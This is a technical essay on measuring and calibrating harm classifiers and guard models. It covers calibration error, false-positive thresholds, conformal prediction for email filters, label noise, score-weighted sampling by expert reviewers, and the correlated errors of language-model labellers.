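A model can have a low ECE and still have very poor recall. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on the same balanced set of about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE of 16.8% and missed only 7.5%, though it also flagged 27% of benign items. OLMo's overall ECE also doesn't show that its ECE was 31% on harmful items and 6% on benign ones.

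Hu then fitted a temperature for each model on half of the items and measured the ECE on the other half. The ECE fell to between about a third and a sixth of its original value, but no verdict at the 0.5 threshold changed, so OLMo still missed just as much harm. The study compares models at their default decisions and doesn't show how they would rank at a shared false-positive rate of 1%. With about 700 benign items, only about seven would determine where that threshold fell.

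Some models can't reach a low false-positive rate without losing most of their recall. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined a guard for text and images that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The guard kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. If such a guard gives 5% of benign texts a score of 1, no threshold can flag only a fifth of them, so the operator has to accept a false-positive rate of 5% or give up nearly all detections.

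Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score without writing any reasoning. Its ECE was 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling, and its scores cover the whole range, so the threshold can be adjusted. The two guards also differ in underlying models and training methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning causes the problem.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found more generally that reasoning can improve accuracy while reducing recall at strict thresholds. In its results, average accuracy was also a poor guide to recall at these thresholds. Three variants of one language model with 32 billion weights had average accuracies between 80.5% and 82.2%, but their average recall at a false-positive rate of 1% ranged from 24% to 36%.

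Counting confident mistakes separately is one way to examine the top of the score range. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often guard models are wrong with a confidence above 90%. For a safeguard that blocks at 0.9, the benign texts among these mistakes are its false alarms. Log loss can also reveal confident mistakes. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 9B had similar average ECEs in these tests, 12.7% and 11.9%, but their log losses were 1.69 and 0.40.

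Lek and colleagues' model, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. The difference determines the score. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard 8B, and it made fewer confident mistakes. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful texts above benign ones, which matters for a threshold chosen from a false-positive rate.

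All four guard-model studies treat benchmark labels as the truth, but those labels contain errors too. Each study includes BeaverTails, where agreement rates suggest that a typical worker mislabels at least 9% of items. Hu had two language models relabel 150 items from six of the benchmarks, and each model's labels differed from the benchmark labels on roughly 6%. That is high agreement by most standards, but the disputed items could still determine where the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate falls.

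None of these studies isolates label noise as a cause of poor calibration. LLaDA-Guard's ECE was 14.2% on BeaverTails and 1.9% on a benchmark derived from XSTest. Noisier labels could explain some of that gap, but so could different policies, harder texts or a closer match with the training data.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to email filters. Their system compares each new email with *n* emails that are known to be legitimate and calculates

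$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of legitimate emails with at least as high a score}}{n+1}$$

It then acts on the email if *p* is at most the target rate α. With 2,000 legitimate emails and a target of 1%, it acts if no more than 19 of them score at least as high as the new one.

The guarantee holds because a new legitimate email from the same source as the other 2,000 is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top 1% is therefore at most 1%. Tied scores count against flagging, so ties can only lower the chance that it is flagged. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores or even a good classifier, although a useless one would catch almost nothing.

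The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of legitimate emails the developer might have drawn. Any one set, especially a small one, can produce a threshold that is too low. With 100 emails, the false-positive rate of a BERT classifier averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation was also 0.6 percentage points. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 emails. Yao and colleagues' rule is stricter because it limits the chance that the false-positive rate at the developer's chosen threshold will exceed the target.

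Bista and colleagues tested the method on public collections of legitimate, spam and phishing emails, with a target of 1%. They compared it with a threshold they chose in the usual way on validation data.

| Classifier | Usual threshold: false positives | Recall | Conformal threshold: false positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
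| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Claude and GPT-4o, which estimated the probability of phishing without special training, returned only 11 and 10 different scores, respectively. Ties probably explain why the usual threshold produced too many false positives, since a cutoff meant to flag the top 1% can land on a score shared by many emails and flag them all. The conformal rule raised the threshold to the next available score. For GPT-4o, this lowered the false-positive rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, with no threshold available in between, and reduced recall by a third. Bista and colleagues consider the result too poor to use. Averaging three GPT-4o runs gave finer scores and raised recall to 73% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

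Temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave the same decisions as the usual threshold for both language models, because neither method can separate emails with the same score. For BERT, whose scores took more than 1,000 different values, the conformal threshold made little difference to recall, but it reduced false positives from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails in a simulated inbox where 2% of emails were malicious.

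### The population behind the guarantee

The guarantee covers new emails that resemble the ones labelled legitimate, so it depends on those labels. Bashari and colleagues used the same conformal rule in their image experiments, where contamination made the thresholds too strict and reduced the number of detections. The false-positive rate stayed within the guaranteed limit, but the rule does not guarantee any level of recall.

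Legitimate emails can also be a biased sample. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed examples come from sources such as automatically cleared emails and customer reports. If most of them are emails that an earlier filter cleared, the set lacks legitimate emails that look suspicious, so the new threshold will be too low. The same thing happens when workers label alarming but benign texts as harmful.

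Even with perfect labels, a threshold's false-positive rate holds only for traffic like that used to set it. Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on Enron emails and tested it on another collection, where the false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. If new traffic differs from the old by a total variation distance ε (the largest possible difference in the probability of any event), the guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate rises from α to α + ε. A distance of 0.05 could raise the limit from 1% to 6%. Any change to the model or its instructions also requires a new threshold.

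False-positive rates can differ much more between kinds of benign text. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports on classifiers that read a chatbot's internal activations. One classifier, with its threshold set on harmless prompts that sounded alarming, flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training. The chatbot refused only 4% of these harmless prompts. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, a fine-tuned guard with a 1% false-positive rate on WildChat flagged 9.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which sound dangerous.

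The user's question can also affect the score of a chatbot's answer. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe question and then with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard labelled the answers unsafe 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe questions, and LLaDA-Guard did so six points more often. A threshold set on harmless conversations could therefore block many safe answers to unsafe questions.

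An overall false-positive rate of 1% can also hide large differences between groups of users. If the safeguard blocks 10% of harmless posts in a dialect that makes up 5% of benign traffic, and about 0.5% of other harmless posts, the overall rate is still 1%. Bista and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover fairness between groups. It doesn't cover attacks either. Someone who rewrites phishing emails to get lower scores can bring recall close to zero without changing the false-positive rate.

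## Checking scores with a small set of trusted labels

A classifier that copies the workers' mistakes passes every check on their labels, so crowd labels alone can't show whether its scores match the policy. Few teams can afford to have experts relabel a whole dataset, but a few thousand trusted labels can help a lot if the developer saves them for the steps where crowd labels are misleading.

### The order of the steps

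The developer first chooses the epoch, for example by comparing the loss after recalibration. Crowd labels are usually good enough for this because their errors rarely change which epoch looks better, although one-sided errors can favour a model that misses more harm. If two epochs look equally good, an expert can choose between them by reading only the items they classify differently. In the earlier example of one-sided errors, the two models disagreed on 150 of 1,000 items. An expert would find 100 of these harmful and 50 benign, so the model that flags all 150 is right on twice as many of them as the other model.

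Next comes the recalibration, which needs trusted labels because crowd labels would pull the scores back towards the frequency of the workers' verdicts. (Calibrators for noisy labels need fewer trusted labels, but most of them rely on error rates that the developer has to get from somewhere.) Temperature scaling is too limited for this step, since it can't move a score across 0.5. A map with two numbers can:

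$$\text{new logit} = a \times \text{old logit} + b$$

Here *a* corrects overconfidence or underconfidence, and *b* moves all scores up or down. A few hundred trusted labels should be enough to fit these two numbers, as long as the labels include plenty of both classes. The developer can then use the map until the traffic or the model changes. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) describes a related practice at Pinterest, which fits such a map on one labelled sample and reuses it across many experiments.

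An operator must choose the threshold after the scores are final. One who wants to block texts that are at least 90% likely to be harmful can then set it at 0.9. One who wants a false-positive rate of 1%, with or without a conformal guarantee, needs a set of truly benign items. Crowd labels can supply most of that set, but experts should read all the high-scoring items, however the workers labelled them. Workers mislabel some of these items, so the experts must remove harmful ones labelled benign from the set and add benign ones labelled harmful.

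The last step is to measure the finished safeguard once, on trusted labels that were not used in any earlier step. If a developer sets the threshold so that it flags 10 of 1,000 benign items, the false-positive rate on those items is 1% because the threshold was chosen to make it so. The true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.7%, and the developer needs new items to estimate it. A developer who dislikes the result and moves the threshold needs another new set, because the previous one influenced the new threshold.

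### How many trusted labels are enough

The calculation behind the earlier minimum of 299 benign items also gives a simple test of a finished safeguard. If the safeguard flags none of 300 benign items, the developer can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below about 1%. The test suits a safeguard whose true rate is well below 1%. A safeguard with a true rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, while one with a true rate of exactly 1% fails about 95% of the time.

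Measuring a rate takes more items than bounding it. For a share *p* measured on *n* items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| What the developer wants to know | Trusted labels needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A false-positive rate near 1% | 9,500 benign items | 0.2 points |
| A recall near 80% | 400 harmful items | 4 points |
| Whether scores near 0.9 mean 90% | 140 items with such scores | 5 points |

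These numbers apply to each group separately, so a developer who wants equally precise estimates of recall for coded and plain threats needs 400 of each.

If the 9,500 benign items come from a random sample of ordinary traffic, an expert only has to read the hundred or so messages that the safeguard flags. Nearly all the rest are benign, so counting them all as benign hardly changes the denominator of the false positive rate.

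Recall takes the most labeling to measure. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample needs 400,000 messages to contain 400 harmful ones. At a minute per message, that is about 6,700 hours of reading, or more than three years' work for one expert. Meta reports the same difficulty in measuring how often users of its platforms see forbidden content, because rarely viewed violations require very large samples.

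### Sampling by score

The way round this is to read more of the messages that are likely to be harmful, then weight each one by the number of messages it represents. Suppose a million messages include 1,000 harmful ones, and the safeguard blocks scores above 0.7. Experts read 2,500 messages from three bands:

| Score | Messages | Truly harmful | Read by experts | Weight | Harmful ones found | Estimated total |
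|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 2,000 | 800 | 500 | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 20,000 | 160 | 1,000 | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| Below 0.1 | 978,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 978 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 800 / 960, or 83%, close to the true 80%. A random sample of 2,500 would have contained only two or three harmful messages. The same labels can also be used to check calibration. In the top band, 40% of the messages are harmful, so an average score of 0.85 there would be far too high. This comparison needs no weights because every message within a band had the same chance of selection.

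The bottom band is the weak point. The 1,000 messages sampled from it have a 4% chance of including one of its 40 harmful ones. That single message would count as 978, and the estimated recall would fall to 800 / 1,938, or 41%. If the sample contains no harmful messages, the band's harm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 2,900 missed messages and a recall of only 21%. To show with 95% confidence that the band contains fewer than 100 harmful messages, experts would have to read about 29,000 of its messages and find none harmful, though this is still far fewer than 400,000.

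An expert's mistakes can distort the estimate as much as bad luck can. If experts wrongly label one benign message in 1,000 as harmful, there is a 63% chance of at least one such mistake in the bottom band. A second expert should therefore check every "harmful" label in that band before anyone relies on the estimate.

Pinterest deals with these problems daily. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

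$$\text{views} \times (\text{risk score}^{\gamma} + \varepsilon)$$

where the small constant *ε* ensures that even items with very low scores can enter the sample. With *γ* = 1, the setting in use, samples from three policy areas contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. A larger *γ* concentrates on high scores even more, but in a simulation, raising it to 4 made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few low-scoring items then carried enormous weights. The company's software flags days on which a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate. If the change triggers an alert, experts check those items before anyone treats it as real.

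In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) of Amazon obtained similar savings when estimating a classifier's error rate. They divided the data into groups and favoured likely errors when choosing which items to label within each group. With 100 labels on a handwritten-digit dataset where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, their method's mean squared error was about a ninth of random sampling's. Favouring likely errors without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling on a small medical dataset, where the classifier's scores predicted its mistakes poorly.

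This risk is serious for a harm classifier trained on crowd labels. If workers overlooked coded threats, the classifier gives those threats low scores, and experts won't see them if the sample is chosen by those same scores. Using a different model's scores or user reports to choose part of the sample can help experts find them.

Moderators' past decisions can't reliably replace a sample, because they usually come from a queue that leaves most messages out. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* that moderators improve a system's decisions more when they review the comments scoring nearest 0.5 than when they review those with the highest scores. This is a sensible way to run a queue, but comments with very low scores may never enter it, and weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of selection.

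### Theodon

*Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes Theodon, a Meta system that combines score-based sampling with crowd labels. Violations often make up less than 0.1% of the content, so a classifier picks out likely ones for workers to label. This classifier is only for sampling, and other classifiers remove content. Each item typically gets no more than three labels.

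Theodon then estimates how three things vary with the classifier's score: the share of items that truly break the rules, each worker's chance of recognising a violation, and each worker's chance of recognising a harmless item. It models each as a smooth curve without assuming a particular shape. The first curve is a recalibration map, which turns a raw score into the probability of a true violation. The other two are one minus the miss rate *m* and one minus the false-alarm rate *f*, which can now differ between low and high scores. In production, Meta used the curves to calibrate the sampling classifier, estimate how common violations were and monitor the workers.

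Nguyen and colleagues tested the calibration on public data with known true labels. One set contained about 5,000 sentences from film reviews, which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had marked as positive or negative. With three labels per sentence, Theodon lowered the ECE of a simple classifier from 23.0% to 6.6%. A version that assumed each worker's error rates were constant lowered it to 8.1%. On a smaller collection of music clips, letting the error rates vary did not help (4.1% against 4.0% with constant rates).

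In the film-review data, Nguyen and colleagues also examined the worker with the most labels, who recognised positive sentences less reliably when the classifier had scored them low. If harm labels follow the same pattern, workers miss harm most often where the classifier also misses it. The evidence is weakest in the lowest score range, where even this worker had labelled too few positive sentences to calculate a miss rate directly.

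Theodon uses no expert labels. It infers the truth from how workers agree and disagree, initially assuming that they are right about 80% of the time and err independently once the score is known. If all the workers passed the dry chemistry text, they would be indistinguishable from accurate workers who had read a harmless text. A system like this can make a small trusted set more useful, but the developer still needs that set to find the mistakes that workers share.

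### Experts and cheaper reviewers

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) tests human reviewers and language models against a "golden set" of labels from specialists in Pinterest's policies. On adult content, the majority vote of three ordinary reviewers had a recall 4.0 percentage points higher than a single reviewer's and a false-positive rate 2.8 points lower. Several language models found more violations than the single reviewer but also raised many more false alarms. With one prompt, GPT-5's recall was 13.5 points higher than the single reviewer's, and its false-positive rate was 16.5 points higher. With a stricter prompt, its false-positive rate was slightly lower than the reviewer's, but its recall was 10.3 points lower.

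Language models are nonetheless attractive because they are cheap. Pinterest cut the cost of its estimates of forbidden content by a factor of more than 30 when it replaced the votes of three reviewers with a language model. The expert labels are then used to monitor the model. False alarms matter most here because forbidden content is rare.

Tian and colleagues deliberately fill their golden set with rare and difficult cases, and the adult-content set is balanced between violations and harmless items, so its false-positive rates don't carry over to ordinary traffic. Engineers also repeatedly test new prompts against the golden set, so it becomes part of development. Pinterest therefore also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, which gives error rates for the content users see.

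### Relabelling the items most likely to be wrong

Another way to save money is to recheck only suspicious labels. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared three ways to spend 12,000 crowd annotations on training data. The targeted method labels 10,000 items once, trains a model with early stopping, and buys two more labels for each of the 1,000 items with the highest loss. These are the average accuracies of three models, one much larger than the others:

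| Use of 12,000 annotations | Offensive language | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items, one label each | 81.5% | 61.3% |
| 4,000 items, three labels each | 80.4% | 59.8% |
| 10,000 items, with 1,000 relabelled | 81.6% | 62.0% |

Labelling every item three times worked worst, because it left the models with a third as many training items. Relabelling did better than single labels, but on offensive language its 0.1-point advantage was smaller than the variation between training runs. In the sentiment data, about 57% of the items picked using one model's loss were mislabelled, so loss is a useful guide to labelling errors.

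The same method is dangerous for a calibration check. Suppose a model scores 1,000 posts at 0.9, but only 700 are harmful. Workers miss 70 of the harmful posts. They also wrongly flag 200 of the 300 benign ones, perhaps because these are in a dialect that the workers misread, and the model has learned the same mistake. The crowd labels therefore mark 630 + 200 = 830 posts as harmful.

An expert now rereads the 170 posts that the workers labelled benign, because the model's scores disagree with those labels. The expert finds that 70 of them are harmful and corrects their labels, which brings the number of posts labelled harmful to 900. The scores of 0.9 now look perfectly calibrated, although the true share of harmful posts is 70%. The corrections were all right, but they moved the measured share further from the true one because nobody reread the 200 benign posts that both the workers and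 the model had wrongly judged harmful.

Medical researchers also face this problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. In a method called discrepancy analysis, they run a third test only on patients for whom a new test and an imperfect older one disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that researchers typically advise against this method because it gives biased estimates.

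Corrected benchmarks can have the same bias. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), people reviewed only the labels an algorithm had flagged, and the rest counted as correct. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that the measured performance of nine models generally rose after experts corrected errors that language models had helped find. Much of that rise may be real, but rechecking only the labels that differ from models' answers would tend to raise measured performance anyway.

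Having the expert reread some of the undisputed posts as well fixes this. If the expert reads a random 100 of the 830 posts that the workers flagged, about 24 will be benign. Each post in the sample represents 8.3 flagged posts, so an estimated 200 of the 830 are benign, and the corrected share is about 70%.

### When several language models agree

GuardZoo, a benchmark for guard models, uses agreement between language models to decide which conversations need human labels. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets, including BeaverTails. They had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku label each one as safe or unsafe and name the categories of harm. All three models agreed completely on 20,133 conversations, and Mo and colleagues accepted those labels unchanged. Human annotators decided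 the labels for the other 12,327.

This cut the human work by 62% and let the annotators concentrate on the hard cases. They came from a stable team of 20 to 30 people at a data company, who had passed an exam on the categories and had their work spot-checked daily. But the checks that Mo and colleagues describe cover only the annotators' labels, not those accepted because the three models agreed. Those labels are trustworthy only if the models rarely make the same mistake.

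There is good reason to doubt that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli converts their correlation into a number of independent votes:

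$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

where *k* is the number of models and *φ̄* the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39 this gives 2.2, and even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 2.6. The task was not about harm, and many of the pairs were ambiguous, so the share of wrong unanimous labels in GuardZoo could be quite different.

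Models can make the same errors on harm labels too. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model labelled 60.4% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech and a Qwen model labelled 53.3% as hate speech. The two rates add up to 113.7%, so the models must have agreed on the wrong label for at least 13.7% of these tweets.

People also make systematic mistakes, and the models are sometimes right when the two disagree. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations on which the majority of three models disagreed with the majority of three annotators. One recurring cause was that annotators gave a conversation only one harm category when several applied. But reviewing disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the models and the annotators both make.

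Checking a modest sample of the agreed labels would show how far they can be trusted. If experts checked a random 300 of GuardZoo's 20,133 agreed labels and found no mistakes, the experts could be 95% confident that fewer than about 200 of the 20,133 are wrong.
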